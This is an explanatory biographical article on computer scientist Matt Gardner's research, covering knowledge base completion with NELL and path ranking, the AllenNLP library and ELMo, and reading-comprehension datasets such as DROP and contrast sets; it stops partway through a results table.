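# Matt Gardner: career and research in natural language processing

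## Career outline and doctoral work on the NELL knowledge base

Matt Gardner is an American computer scientist who works on natural language processing. He started out at Brigham Young University in Utah, took his doctorate under Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and then joined the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle, where he wrote the original version of the software library AllenNLP. He then moved to Microsoft Semantic Machines and later to Scaled Cognition. His page in the computer science bibliography DBLP, *Matt Gardner 0001*, lists all of these affiliations except Scaled Cognition and separates his papers from those of namesakes at Boston Dynamics and Clemson University.

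His earliest papers, written with Kevin Seppi and Andrew McNabb and published between 2009 and 2012, concern particle swarm optimization rather than language. In this search method, many candidate solutions move through a space of possibilities toward the best points found so far.

At Carnegie Mellon, Gardner turned to knowledge bases, which store facts as relations between two things, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Even large knowledge bases have big gaps, and knowledge base completion is the task of inferring the missing facts from the existing ones. On his web page from the AI2 years, Gardner describes much of his thesis as exploring how two families of completion methods connect. Graph-based methods treat the facts as a network and look for routes through it. Embedding-based methods give each word, relation or thing a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get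 similar numbers, and predict facts by doing arithmetic on the lists.

Gardner's later interests were semantic parsing (translating a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute, such as a database query) and reading comprehension (answering questions about a given passage). His doctoral work is related to these interests, since much of it examines what happens when raw text is added to a store of formal facts.

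### NELL

Gardner's doctoral work mostly used the knowledge base of NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that Mitchell's group built to read the web continuously and store the facts it extracts. NELL starts from a hand-made list of categories (such as athlete, city and river) and relations between them, with a few examples of each. From the examples it learns the wording that tends to surround them, such as "X plays for Y". It then runs those patterns over huge numbers of web pages and stores the results as candidate facts, each with a confidence score. It does little analysis of any single sentence and relies on the same fact appearing in many places.

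NELL checks candidate beliefs partly by comparing the results of several extractors that use different evidence, such as the words around a name, the layout of lists on a page, or the spelling of the name itself. Its confidence in a candidate rises when the extractors agree and falls when the candidate breaks a rule about the categories, such as the rule that a river cannot play for a team. NELL promotes the candidates that pass to beliefs and uses them as examples in the next round. Mistakes also spread this way, because NELL learns wrong patterns from wrong beliefs, and the group has had to correct some mistakes by hand.

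The NELL knowledge base is large and patchy. The copy Gardner used for experiments in 2014 held 1.2 million entities and 3.4 million facts across 520 types of relation. He and his co-authors picked their test relations by hand, partly because NELL's precision on some of the others was low.

According to DBLP, Gardner is one of 25 authors on the project's overview paper, *Never-Ending Learning*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2015, and one of 26 on the version that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2018. His individual contribution is hard to identify from such long author lists but clearer from the papers he led, most of which deal with inferring facts that NELL had not extracted from any page.

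### Path ranking

Gardner started from the Path Ranking Algorithm, which Ni Lao and William Cohen introduced in 2010. Lao wrote his 2012 thesis, *Efficient Random Walk Inference with Knowledge Bases*, on this kind of inference at Carnegie Mellon, where Gardner also studied. Cohen chaired the thesis committee, and Mitchell was a member. In an early trial on about 500,000 NELL beliefs, path ranking nearly doubled the precision of NELL's previous rule learner among the top 100 predictions.

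The algorithm treats the knowledge base as a graph, with a node for each thing and a labelled edge for each fact. To learn a relation, such as which league an athlete plays in, it runs random walks from both ends of each known pair. It counts how often each sequence of edge labels links an athlete to the right league and keeps the most frequent sequences. This pruning is unavoidable because 520 relation types and paths of up to three edges give about 141 million possible sequences.

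Next it computes a number for each pair and each surviving path. The number is the probability that a random walk which starts at the athlete, and must follow exactly that sequence of labels, ends at the league in question. Where several edges carry the required label, the walk picks one at random. Finally a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, learns how much weight each path deserves. Gardner, Talukdar and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Learning and Inference in a Large Knowledge-base using Latent Syntactic Cues*, write the score for source s, target t and relation r as

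Score(s, t, r) = Σ P(s → t; π) · θ(r, π)

where the sum runs over the kept paths π, P is the walk probability and θ is the learned weight.

Suppose Ana plays for the Hawks, the Hawks play in the Northern League, and Ana's sport is hockey. The knowledge base lists four hockey leagues, including the Northern and the Southern, but doesn't record which one Ana plays in. The path "plays for team, team plays in league" takes a walker from Ana to the Northern League with probability 1 and to the Southern League with probability 0. The path "plays sport, sport has league" reaches each of the four leagues with probability 0.25. If training has given the team path a weight of 3 and the sport path a weight of 1, with a constant of −2, the Northern League scores −2 + 3 + 0.25 = 1.25, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 78%. The Southern League scores −1.75, which becomes about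 15%.

One advantage is that people can read the result. The team path amounts to the rule that if an athlete plays for a team, and the team plays in a league, then the athlete probably plays in that league. The weight shows how much the rule affects the model's predictions.

Path ranking cannot predict anything about two nodes if no path connects them. This is a weakness because an incomplete knowledge base is by definition missing edges.

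### Edges taken from text

Gardner first tried to add more edges to the graph by extracting them from text. His collaborator Partha Talukdar and others in the group had extracted subject-verb-object triples, such as (Alex Rodriguez, "plays for", NY Yankees), from a crawl of 500 million web documents. Talukdar (2013), in *604 million SVO triples from Web text*, offered the collection to other researchers with a warning that nobody had cleaned it. Lao and others had already tried adding parsed text to the graph, but they labeled their edges only with grammatical relations like "subject" and "object", not with the words. Gardner's 2013 paper used the verbs as labels. If NELL records which championship the Yankees play in but has no link between Rodriguez and the Yankees, a "plays for" edge supplies the step needed to infer that Rodriguez plays in that championship.

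Naively adding verbs to the graph made things worse. For the relation between a city and the river it lies on, NELL's own edges yielded 908 candidate paths, and adding verbs raised that to 73,820. The model kept 750 in either case. The same relation can be worded in too many ways, so a path through "flows through" in the training data is of no use when the test data has "runs through".

To fix this, Gardner and colleagues replaced verbs with labels derived from embeddings. They built a table with a row for each verb and a column for each subject-object pair, filled it with counts, and compressed it by principal components analysis, which reduces a wide table to a few columns that preserve most of the variation. Verbs that link the same pairs end up with similar rows. In the version that worked best, each verb received several labels, one for each column where its numbers were most extreme,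 and a path could match on any of them. For the relation between athletes and teams, "signed", "have" and "led" ended up with the same representation.

They tested on 15 NELL relations, training on 90% of the known facts and holding back the rest. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, recall is the share of held-back facts that the model predicts, and F1 combines the two.

| Edges in the graph | Precision | Recall | F1 |
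|---|---|---|---|
| NELL facts only | 0.800 | 0.331 | 0.468 |
| plus verbs | 0.804 | 0.271 | 0.405 |
| plus embedding labels (best version) | 0.868 | 0.424 | 0.570 |

Results for individual relations varied widely around the average. F1 for an athlete's team rose from 0.22 to 0.64, and for a city's river from 0.05 to 0.31. But F1 for an athlete's league, which was already high with NELL's own edges, fell from 0.81 to 0.74, and for which teams play each other it fell from 0.47 to 0.21. NELL had no relation closely related to the one between city and river, and plain path ranking had relied on the inference that cities in the same state probably lie on the same river. The athlete's team relation gained the most of all 15 even though NELL already had closely related information, such as which athletes had led a team, so a lack of related relations does not explain where text helped.

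### Walks that follow similar edges

Turning an embedding back into a fixed label loses information. The labels mean little if the grouping is too coarse and fail to match if it is too fine, and a verb on the border between groups is a problem in either case. *Incorporating Vector Space Similarity in Random Walk Inference over Knowledge Bases* (Gardner, Talukdar and colleagues, 2014) dropped the labels and used the embeddings directly in the random walk. Jayant Krishnamurthy, who later worked with Gardner on semantic parsing, was a co-author.

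In ordinary path ranking, a walker whose path calls for a "flows through" edge, at a node that has none, must go back to the start. In the new version it may take a similar edge instead. The probability of taking edge e when the path calls for edge π is proportional to

exp(β · v(e) · v(π))

where v gives an edge's embedding, the product of the two embeddings measures their similarity, and β controls how picky the walk is. Going back to the start remains an option, with a probability proportional to exp(β · α) for some chosen α. With β at infinity and α above the similarity of any two different edges, the formula gives back the original algorithm exactly.

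In the paper's illustration, the vector for "flows through" is [0.2, −0.1, 0.9] and the vector for "runs through" is [0.1, −0.3, 0.8], which makes their similarity 0.77. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the node also has an unrelated edge with a similarity of 0.1, and that β is 5 and α is 0.5. The walker then follows "runs through" about 77% of the time, restarts 20% of the time and follows the unrelated edge 3% of the time, whereas the old walk would have restarted every time.

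The same paper restructured the graph by giving noun phrases their own nodes and joining them to entities with "alias" edges. The 2013 version had attached verb edges directly to every entity that a noun phrase might refer to, which created nonsensical links and used up the available disk space when applied to Freebase, a much bigger, partly volunteer-written knowledge base. With the new graph, one machine could handle 67 million Freebase facts plus 28 million triples from text, where an earlier approach by Lao and others had needed a cluster of 500 machines.

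The separate nodes had an apparently unplanned benefit. The model learned to guess which language an ethnic group speaks by going from the group to its name, and then from the name to anything else that shares it. For example, the Maori speak a language also called Maori.

Gardner and colleagues tested 10 NELL relations and 24 Freebase relations. Mean average precision is high when a method ranks all the true facts high, and a true fact the method never predicts counts as zero. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on how high the first correct answer ranks.

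| Graph | NELL, average precision | NELL, reciprocal rank | Freebase, average precision | Freebase, reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.098 | 0.635 | 0.138 | 0.614 |
| plus verbs | 0.111 | 0.763 | 0.147 | 0.639 |
| plus clustered verbs | 0.140 | 0.900 | 0.162 | 0.651 |
| plus embedding walks | 0.154 | 0.900 | 0.175 | 0.670 |

The gains in average precision are statistically significant on both knowledge bases, but the scores are still low, mostly because of poor recall. On NELL, around 30% of queries produced no prediction, and excluding them raises the best method's average precision to 0.45. Adding verbs no longer lowered performance on average, though this test differs from the one in 2013 and the scores are not directly comparable.

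The researchers measured the Freebase improvement only on facts with some possible connection in the text, because when they first sampled facts at random, the chance of picking one that text edges could help with was negligible. The improvement across Freebase as a whole would presumably be tiny.

They also tried merging near-duplicate paths to shrink the model, but this made no difference. They concluded that the obstacle was missing connections, not too many parameters.

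Gardner put the code for both papers online. In *Papers Using This Code*, he recommends the newest version, admits breaking the 2013 release by deleting files to shrink the download, and explains how to manually repair the 2014 data, which a later update made incompatible.

### Dropping the probabilities

The third change concerned the core of the method, the walk probabilities. In *Efficient and Expressive Knowledge Base Completion Using Subgraph Feature Extraction* (2015), Gardner and Mitchell found no discernible benefit from these probabilities, which take far more computation than anything else in path ranking.

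Subgraph feature extraction drops the random walk probabilities that the path ranking algorithm uses as feature values. It explores the graph a few steps outward from each node in a pair and records which edge sequences lead to which nodes. Where the two explorations meet, the joined sequences form paths between the pair. Each path becomes a feature with a value of 1 if it exists and 0 if it does not, and these features go into a logistic regression, as in the path ranking algorithm.

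In the example above, the sport path from Ana to either league would now count as 1 instead of 0.25. With the same weights, the Northern League gets 88% and the Southern 27%. Retraining would change these numbers, but the leagues are in the same order as before. It is not obvious what the 0.25 added, since it depends on how many hockey leagues the knowledge base lists, which has little to do with Ana.

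Without the walks, the computation shrank by about a factor of ten. It also became possible to use features that are not paths between the two nodes at all, for instance an edge sequence that starts at one of them and never reaches the other. On NELL, mean average precision went from 0.432 to 0.528. (The test had changed again, so these figures should not be set beside the 0.154 of the year before.)

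This result suggests that path ranking, though described as random walk inference, worked because of its list of paths and learned weights, and that the walks were just a computationally inefficient way to collect them. In light of this, the embedding walks in the 2014 paper probably helped because they reached targets that a strict walk would have missed, and the exact probabilities they produced may not have mattered much.

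Practical complaints about path-based methods remained. In *Context-aware Path Ranking for Knowledge Base Completion*, Mazumder and Liu (2017) praised these methods for their performance and interpretability, but found that most of them used too much memory and trained on an exponentially large number of features. Richer features do not obviously help with the number of features.

### Graphs, embeddings and the thesis

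The 2013 and 2014 experiments do not show how graph methods compare with embedding methods overall, because they tested only variants of path ranking. Gardner and colleagues did point out in 2013 that path ranking produces usable inference rules, which matrix factorization, a rival embedding method, cannot do. Embedding methods, however, can score any pair of entities they represent numerically, whether or not a path connects them.

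In the 2014 paper, Gardner and colleagues found that embeddings were useful for verbs taken from text but useless for NELL's and Freebase's own relations. They thought this made sense, since a relation like "river flows through city" already groups together many different wordings. This suggests that embeddings help by grouping different wordings, and add little where that has already been done. Google's Knowledge Vault project, from around the same time, also combined the two approaches.

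The bibliographic database CSAuthors, in its entry *Matt Gardner*, dates Gardner's thesis, *Reading and Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, to 2022, but that is very unlikely to be the year he finished. Gardner already wrote about his doctoral studies and the thesis in the past tense on his AI2 page, and he had left AI2 for Microsoft before his 2023 paper from Scaled Cognition. His last papers with Mitchell, apart from the 2018 reprise of the NELL overview, date from 2015, and a thesis from about then would fit. The exact year is uncertain, and 2022 may only be when a repository catalogued the thesis.

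## AllenNLP, a software library for language research

Gardner joined AI2 after his doctorate, sometime between his last Carnegie Mellon papers in 2015 and the spring of 2017. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had started the nonprofit institute partly in the hope of creating a computer that could read a college biology textbook and discuss it. One of AI2's projects, Aristo, tried to answer school science questions. Gardner became the main maintainer of *DeepQA*, a library of neural network code for Aristo's questions. Pradeep Dasigi had started the library, and Mark Neumann and Nelson Liu helped with it.

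### From DeepQA to AllenNLP

DeepQA was built on Keras, a general neural network toolkit that was awkward to use for text. Sentences differ in length, but graphics processors work on rectangular blocks of numbers, so programmers fill out short sentences with dummy entries (padding) and make the model ignore them (masking). Masking mistakes are easy to miss because the program still runs. Suppose a model should spread its attention equally over a three-word sentence that has been padded to five positions. Without a mask, each word gets a fifth of the attention instead of a third, and the padding gets the other 40%. DeepQA's developers thought the main Keras code handled padding and masking badly and supplied tested replacements.

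The team then decided that PyTorch, a newer toolkit, was a better platform for language research. PyTorch can build a different network for each input, which helps with inputs as irregular as sentences. AI2 stopped developing DeepQA and rewrote it in PyTorch as AllenNLP. The new code repository dates from May 15, 2017, and AI2 formed its AllenNLP team that year.

Gardner calls himself the library's original author, but it was a group effort from early on. Dasigi, Neumann and Liu stayed with it, and Joel Grus, Oyvind Tafjord, Matthew Peters, Michael Schmitz and Luke Zettlemoyer also co-wrote the 2018 paper on the library. Grus (2019), in *If Not Notebooks, Then What?*, described himself as an engineer rather than a researcher, whose job was to help researchers succeed. This was a change from DeepQA, where AI2 had warned users that the team was very small and focused on getting research done,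 "not on building this library".

Gardner, Grus and colleagues complained in *AllenNLP* (2018) that research code often hides the important choices among implementation details and is so hard to extend that people rewrite it instead. Models could take over a week to train, and their results depended on the random starting point and on many small settings. A researcher who failed to match a published result therefore had trouble telling whether the idea or the code was at fault.

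### One sentence through the library

A model that labels sentences as positive or negative might be trained on the sentence "this demo is amazing!" A dataset reader loads the sentence from a file and splits it into five tokens, counting the exclamation mark. It puts the tokens in a text field and the correct answer, "positive", in a label field. Together the two fields make an instance, which is one example for training or prediction. Other tasks need different fields, such as a text field for a question, another for a passage, and a span field for where the answer starts and ends in the passage.

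A vocabulary then maps the tokens to numbers, say 14, 902, 6, 371 and 9. If the longest sentence in the batch has eight tokens, the library adds three zeros to this sentence and marks them as padding. It can also group sentences of similar length to reduce padding.

The model turns each number into an embedding. One component, the encoder, can adjust each embedding to reflect the words around it, and another merges the embeddings into a single list of numbers. A last layer uses this list to score the two labels. If "positive" scores 2 and "negative" scores −1, the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. In this example, it is about 0.05 if the correct label is "positive" and about 3.05 if it is "negative". When an instance has no label, the model skips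 the loss and returns only the probabilities, so the same code works for training and for new text.

A configuration file names the parts. The section for this model might look like this:

```
"model": {
  "type": "basic_classifier",
  "text_field_embedder": {
    "token_embedders": {
      "tokens": {"type": "embedding", "embedding_dim": 100}
    }
  },
  "seq2vec_encoder": {"type": "lstm", "input_size": 100, "hidden_size": 50}
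}
```

A registry links each "type" to a piece of Python code. Changing "lstm" to "gru" swaps one kind of encoder for another with no change to the code, because the model accepts any encoder that turns a sequence into a single vector. Researchers can also register their own components. The library stops with an error if a required setting is missing, and it logs every value it uses, including defaults. This makes it easier to run experiments in which only one thing changes.

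DeepQA already had a settings file of this kind, so the idea was older than AllenNLP.

The library also included working versions of well-known models, one of which shows how hard replication was. For textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the AllenNLP version of a 2016 model scored 86.4%, about the same as the original paper and 2% better than most public versions. But Gardner and colleagues attributed that 2% to ELMo, a better kind of word embedding that the original did not use, so they had matched the published score with a different method.

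### ELMo

ELMo, short for Embeddings from Language Models, probably had more influence on the field than the library did. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced it, and Gardner was the fourth of the paper's seven authors. Most earlier methods gave a word the same numbers, called an embedding, wherever it appeared, so "play" had the same embedding in a sentence about baseball as in one about Broadway. ELMo computes a word's embedding from the whole sentence.

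It does this with two language models that share some of their parameters. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other predicts each word from the words after it. Peters and colleagues trained them on about 30 million sentences of ordinary text, which needs no human labels. Each model has two layers of LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one word at a time and carries a memory along. This yields three representations of every word: one based on its spelling alone, and one from each layer, with the two directions joined together. ELMo adds them up:

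ELMo(k) = γ · [s₀ · h₀(k) + s₁ · h₁(k) + s₂ · h₂(k)]

Here h₀(k) is the spelling-based representation of word k, and h₁(k) and h₂(k) come from the two layers. The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and sum to 1, and γ scales the result. Each task's model learns its own weights and γ, while the language models stay fixed. For example, softmax would turn learned raw scores of 0, 1 and 0 into weights of about 21%, 58% and 21%. The task's model receives the ELMo embedding alongside its usual word embedding.

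Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an existing model for each of six tasks. The scores are accuracy for entailment and sentiment, and F1 for the other four.

| Task | Previous best single model | Baseline | Baseline plus ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Textual entailment (SNLI) | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Finding who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
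| Finding which phrases refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Finding names | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 |
| Rating sentiment on a five-point scale | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

The baseline for SQuAD was a model by Christopher Clark and Gardner. ELMo beat the previous best on all six tasks, although its 0.1-point margin on entailment is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (0.17).

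ELMo also reduced the need for labeled data. On the who-did-what task, a model with ELMo and 1% of the training examples did about as well as the baseline with 10%.

The weighted sum of layers contributed less than the paper's emphasis on it might suggest. On SQuAD's development set, using only the top layer raised F1 from 80.8 to 84.7, and using a learned weighted sum of all the layers raised it to 85.2. The layers do differ somewhat, with the first slightly better at identifying parts of speech (97.3% against 96.8%) and the second better at distinguishing word senses (69.0 against 67.4).

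BERT, which Google released in late 2018, soon overtook ELMo. It used the Transformer, an architecture in which each word can draw directly on every other word instead of relying on a memory passed along the sentence. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) had already tried a Transformer in place of ELMo's LSTM that August. Researchers usually trained all of BERT further for each task, instead of keeping it fixed and feeding its output to a separate model. Peters and colleagues had taken a small step in this direction with ELMo, in most cases first training the language models a little more on the task's own text. That raised development accuracy on entailment from 88.9% to 89.5%, but made almost no difference for sentiment.

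### Irvine and AllenNLP Interpret

By April 2019 Gardner had moved to Irvine, California, and become a visiting scholar at UC Irvine, working with Sameer Singh's language group. According to the university's *ICS Partnership with Allen Institute for AI Advances Machine Learning* (2019), AI2 funded graduate students, and Singh's group hosted AI2 staff and interns. The first joint result was DROP, a reading comprehension dataset Gardner had wanted to build before he arrived.

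The partnership also extended the library with *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a set of tools for examining why a model made a particular prediction. Three of the paper's six authors, including Gardner, were at AI2 and three were at Irvine.

A user types a sentence and sees highlights on the words that most affected the model's prediction. In one example, BERT fills the blank in "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient", giving "nurse" a probability of 47.1%, "woman" 16.4% and "doctor" 10.0%. The highlighted words are "emergency" and "her", which suggests that the model relied partly on gender to choose the occupation.

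To find these words, the program treats the model's own prediction as the correct answer and computes the loss. It then works out the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would change with a small change to each number in a word's embedding. The word's importance is the length of that list of rates:

importance(i) = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

where g₁ to g_d are the rates for the d numbers in word i's embedding. With two numbers and rates of 0.3 and −0.4, the importance is 0.5. The squaring removes the signs, so a high value means that the prediction is sensitive to the word, but not that the word favors the prediction. The toolkit has two variants that average gradients over many altered versions of the input, which makes the result less dependent on a single point.

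Other tools change the sentence. One swaps words until the model's prediction changes. For example, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" in "I would recommend it to anyone!" changed the prediction from positive to negative. Another removes as many words as it can without changing the prediction, and often leaves nonsense that the model still classifies confidently.

All of this worked with little extra code because AllenNLP models had a common structure. Every model returned a loss when given a label, and every model converted tokens to embeddings through the same kind of component, so the toolkit could find the gradients.

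### Version 1.0 and the trouble with configuration files

AI2 released version 1.0 of AllenNLP in June 2020. That week Gardner was the guest on NLP Highlights, an AI2 podcast he usually co-hosted with Waleed Ammar, another researcher there. Most episodes were interviews with researchers about their papers, but in *AllenNLP, interviewing Matt Gardner* (2020), Carissa Schoenick, a program manager and communications director at AI2, asked him about the library's origins, early difficulties and design.

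The configuration files that made experiments easy to change also made the library harder to understand. A reader has to know which code each name refers to and how the library fills in anything the file leaves out. The team conceded some of this in its release notes, AI2's *allenai/allennlp v1.0.0*. It said it had "dramatically simplified" the link between files and code, which also made the library easier to use from ordinary Python, and had dropped one default setting because supporting it took "custom magic that wasn't worth the complexity".

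AllenNLP had also duplicated things that PyTorch did well. Version 1.0 replaced its own data-loading system with PyTorch's, which was much faster and worked with other people's code. The team moved the ready-made models to a separate package so that the core library needed less additional software. They also changed how many saved copies of a model the library kept, so that it would "no longer fill up your hard drive".

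Because of these repairs, many old configuration files no longer worked without edits, even though they were meant to let people rerun experiments. A configuration file is a full record of an experiment only when combined with the right version of the software and the data.

AI2 later offered a template for people who preferred to write everything in Python, but it still recommended configuration files, partly because loading a saved model and training on several machines were harder without them.

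Version 1.0 also trained BERT by default, reflecting how far practice had moved since ELMo. Earlier versions had kept BERT fixed by default to save memory and time, as ELMo's language models had been. The new version relied on Hugging Face's transformers library for all models like BERT.

### Use and the end of development

The library clearly had users outside AI2, though nobody seems to have counted them. A copy of AI2's GitHub page for the library, *allenai/allennlp*, records 11,887 stars. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. AI2 (2021) started a gallery of research built with the library, but said it could not find every such project. The gallery includes SPECTER, which makes embeddings of scientific papers, and SmBoP, a semantic parser. *Jack the Reader* (2018), a paper on a rival framework for machine reading, described AllenNLP as the framework with the most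 similar objectives. Gardner and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the library had sped up experiments within AI2, but gave no measurements.

Version 2.0 added models that combine text with images. AI2 later put the library into maintenance mode, announcing on the project's home page that it would add no new features and would answer questions and fix bugs only until December 16, 2022. AI2 explained that "the field is advancing quickly" and it was time for new initiatives. In *AllenNLP Library*, AI2 called the move a "difficult decision" and said the new projects would better fit current research. The last release, 2.10.1, came out in October 2022.

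In the notice, AI2 suggested different replacements for different parts of the library, such as its own Tango for managing experiments and Hugging Face's transformers for turning text into numbers. AllenNLP had been most useful when researchers built a new network for each task and wanted to try different encoders in it. Once most of them started from the same few pretrained Transformers, they had less to swap, and this was probably a large part of what AI2 meant by the field moving on. AI2 knew of no alternative to Interpret or to a set of tools for measuring and reducing bias, and asked for a volunteer to maintain them.

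## Reading-comprehension datasets and the testing of what models learn

By the time Gardner moved to Irvine, models had matched human scores on SQuAD, the most popular reading comprehension dataset, in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. Researchers had also shown that these models failed after small changes to the text. Over the next few years Gardner worked on this mismatch with Sameer Singh, Dheeru Dua, Pradeep Dasigi, Jonathan Berant, Noah Smith and others. They were concerned that a model can get the right answer without having the skill a test is meant to measure.

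### DROP

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of questions that a model could not answer just by finding the right phrase. The name stands for Discrete Reasoning Over the content of Paragraphs, and the reasoning is mostly counting, sorting, comparing, adding and subtracting. Semantic parsing researchers had long used such questions, but usually about tables or databases. DROP's questions were about ordinary text, so a model first had to extract the facts.

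The passages came from Wikipedia, and there were about 7,000. Many were history articles or summaries of American football games, both of which are full of numbers and sequences of events. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw five passages at a time and wrote at least 12 questions and answers for $5. As they wrote each question, an older reading comprehension model called BiDAF, running in AllenNLP, tried to answer it. Workers could submit only the questions BiDAF got wrong. The dataset has 96,567 questions and cost about $60,000.

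In one passage, Denver's kicker Matt Prater scores a 43-yard field goal, and Carolina's John Kasay scores from 39, 44 and 42 yards. To answer "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?", a reader has to find all four field goals, count them for each kicker and compare the totals. The correct answer is Kasay, but the BiDAF model answered Prater.

F1 on DROP measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, and it is zero if a number is wrong.

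| Method | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Model that sees only the question | 8.6 |
| Best semantic parser | 11.5 |
| BiDAF | 27.5 |
| BERT | 32.7 |
| NAQANet | 47.0 |
| Humans (the authors, on 560 questions) | 96.4 |

The question-only model was a check for dataset artifacts, accidental patterns that give answers away. BERT could only copy phrases from the passage. On the development set, it scored 70.1 when the answer was a single phrase but 14.8 when the answer was a number, and most answers are numbers.

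Dua and colleagues' own model, NAQANet, could also count up to nine and do simple addition and subtraction. It did this arithmetic by assigning each number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero. For example, one passage mentions a painting from 1981 that sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million. To find how far the price exceeded the estimate, the model should assign a plus to 16.3 million, a minus to 12 million and a zero to 1981, which gives $4.3 million.

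The semantic parsers used a design that Gardner had developed with Krishnamurthy and Dasigi in 2017. They needed each passage converted into a table, but in a sample of 60 questions, only a quarter of the automatically made tables contained the necessary facts. Training was also a problem because DROP includes answers but not the steps that lead to them. The parsers therefore learned from any query that produced the right answer, and in a sample of 60 questions, only eight had a query that matched the question's meaning.

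General-purpose language models have since closed most of the gap to the human score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores of 92.2 for the reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 90.2 for OpenAI's o1 and 83.7 for GPT-4o. Format may explain part of the remaining gap, since the people who set the human score had also written the scoring rules.

Large models now score similarly on DROP. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), three base models (models not further trained as assistants) score between 88.2 and 88.7, while their scores on a test of factual recall range from 28 to 55. Small base models still differ a lot, with scores from about 30 to 72 in *Think Twice* (2026). *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranks more than 80 other benchmarks above DROP, but developers still use it. It is one of ten development benchmarks in *CausalMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data.

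### Questions that need fewer steps than intended

Another way to make reading comprehension harder was to require facts from several paragraphs. HotpotQA, a dataset by other researchers, pairs each question with two paragraphs that a reader should need and eight distractors. In one example, the reader must give the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that the bonobo's former name was pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can answer from that paragraph alone.

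Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how often such shortcuts work. They built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and takes its answer from the paragraph most likely to contain one. Although it cannot combine paragraphs, it scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. It still scored 52.1 when given only five words of each question, starting from the question word.

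They also gave graduate students 200 questions of the bonobo type, in which one paragraph leads to the other. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1, and a different group, who did not see the linking paragraph, scored 82.1. The researchers then sorted 100 of these questions by hand:

- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 had distractors too weak to compete with the right paragraph.
- 26 contained redundant clues, so part of the question was enough.
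- 8 were simple questions to begin with.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Some HotpotQA questions, however, ask for a comparison, such as which of two writers was born first. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on the comparison questions that clearly needed both paragraphs.

Min and colleagues tried to make the questions harder by choosing distractors that fooled their model. Its score fell to 46.8, but rose to 60.1 after retraining on similar distractors. A question's difficulty therefore depends on the accompanying text and the model's training data, and is hard to judge from the question's wording.

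*MuSiQue* (2021), a later dataset from another group, builds long questions out of short ones, so that the answer to one step is part of the next, and keeps those that seem to need every step. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions to test language models. Questions written by a language model can also look complex without requiring several steps, so *BRIEF* (2024) validates them separately.

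### Question answering as a format

With so many new datasets, reviewers and conference audiences had begun to complain of "yet another QA dataset". In *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argued that question answering is a way of posing problems rather than a problem in itself, so the complaint made as little sense as objecting to yet another classification dataset. "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?", for example, have little in common except that both are questions.

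Gardner and his co-authors proposed a test for whether a task should be called question answering: replace each question with a number and see whether the task changes. If every item asks "What's the sentiment?", the same number can replace every question, and the task is really classification. "When was [person] born?" needs only a number and a name, so the task is filling slots in a database. DROP's questions can't be reduced this way because they combine conditions in too many ways, so a model has to understand the question as well as the passage. Gardner and his co-authors admitted that the line is fuzzy for complicated templates.

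They saw three good reasons to use the question-answering format. First, people may want to ask a machine the questions. Second, questions may be a cheap and flexible way to probe understanding, since any native speaker can write them without learning a linguistic notation. Third, a model trained on question answering may transfer to a closely related task. They doubted the value of turning every task into question answering, because an attempt in 2018 had mostly lowered performance compared with training on each task separately. That advice has dated, since today's language models handle translation, classification and much else through one text interface. The distinction between task and format has lasted better, and *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of the field's datasets, adopted it.

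### Contrast sets

DROP still had artifacts, even though its questions were written against a live model. The most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the passage. A test set drawn from the same data has the same patterns, so a model that relies on them still gets a good score.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed that a dataset's creators edit some of its test items by hand, making small changes that usually alter the right answer. Gardner led the project, which had 26 authors, including Singh, Dua, Dasigi, Berant and Smith.

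One of their datasets contains questions about which of two events came first. In an original item, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so she was picked first. The edited item replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order. A model that has learned only that selection usually happens first in such sentences will get the edited item wrong.

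Formally, a contrast set is a sample of items that lie within some small distance of an original item, together with their correct answers. A model's contrast consistency is the percentage of sets in which it gets every item right. The reported figures include the original item in the set. If a model gets 80% of items right and its mistakes are independent, it will get every item right in only 51% of sets of three (0.8³), so consistency tends to be lower than accuracy even for a model with no special weakness.

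The authors edited ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. The scores are accuracy, F1 or similar measures, and are not comparable between rows.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
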